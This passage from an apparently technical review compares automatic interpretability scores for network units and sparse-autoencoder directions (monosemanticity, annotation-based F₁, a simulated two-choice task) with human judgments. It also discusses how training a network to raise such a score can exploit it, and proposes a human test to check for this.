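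Some of this conflict probably comes from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues used the monosemanticity score as printed, which divides by the number of pairs, so a unit that is active in few photos gets a low score however alike those photos are. Their three types of autoencoder had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their activations switched on, and the average score fell in that order for every network and photo collection. Repeating the analysis with the weighted average would show how much disagreement remains.

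The other automatic measures also don't settle whether learned directions do better than neurons, because the answer can depend on the measure. In an exploratory comparison using their simulated task, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a network's original units and the directions of two kinds of sparse autoencoder, whereas Pach and colleagues found a large one.

Klotz and colleagues score units against human annotations instead of using similarity. Their score, F₁, is twice the number of photos where the unit is active and the attribute is present, divided by the sum of the number where the unit is active and the number with the attribute. Suppose 60 photos show a striped belly, and a unit is active in 40 photos, 30 of them with the stripes. Then F₁ = 60/100 = 0.60. Because several units may share an attribute, the method can add a second unit. If that unit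 is active in 25 other photos, 20 of them striped, the pair reaches 100/125 = 0.80.

A second score, based on their pairs of edited photos, measures whether the matched units switch on or off as they should. Both scores dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, but the average monosemanticity score barely changed. This suggests that the monosemanticity score may misjudge coherence but doesn't prove it, since annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT as often as in those for neurons.

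The two scores of Klotz and colleagues can also diverge. For one type of autoencoder trained on bird photos, the match with annotations kept improving up to 2,048 directions, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell steeply. The larger autoencoders apparently contained units that tend to be active when an attribute is present but don't respond to the attribute itself.

### Training for the score

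An automatic measure that agrees with people about one kind of model may not agree with them about another, as research on topic models shows. The usual measure in that field counts how often a topic's words occur together in a large collection of text. Researchers developed it for older models, and newer ones based on neural networks scored clearly higher on it. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared one classical and two neural models using the intruder task and ratings, and found no clear winner in people's responses, although there was one in the automatic scores.

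Units selected for a high score will, on average, be less exceptional on human accuracy. If the correlation between the two is 0.80, units that score two standard deviations above average will average only 1.6 above on human accuracy. If it is 0.48, they will average less than one above. Training a network to raise the score is riskier, because it can produce units unlike any that people were tested on, and the correlation was not measured for such units.

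In the study by Pach and colleagues, the best units of the widest autoencoders had monosemanticity scores of 1.00. The score is a weighted average of the similarity between photos, so it can only be that high if the photos that activate the unit have practically identical DINOv2 embeddings. This suggests that training for similarity would favour units that respond to duplicates.

The simulated two-choice task has a different weakness. When Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the photos, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Maximising the score alone would therefore mean stopping training after the first pass. They hope that a version of the score will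 one day help to train more understandable networks, but warn that a network might score very well and still be hard for people to understand.

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the units. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that public data for evaluating written explanations contain structural shortcuts that could be used to inflate results.

Judging the finished network with a different similarity program would catch some of these problems, but not errors that both programs share. The direct check is to test people on units from the optimised network and from an ordinary one, matched for their automatic score. If people do worse on the optimised units, the training has exploited the score. With 84 units from each network and 30 answers per unit, the test would need about 5,000 answers and cost well under $1,000 at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet.
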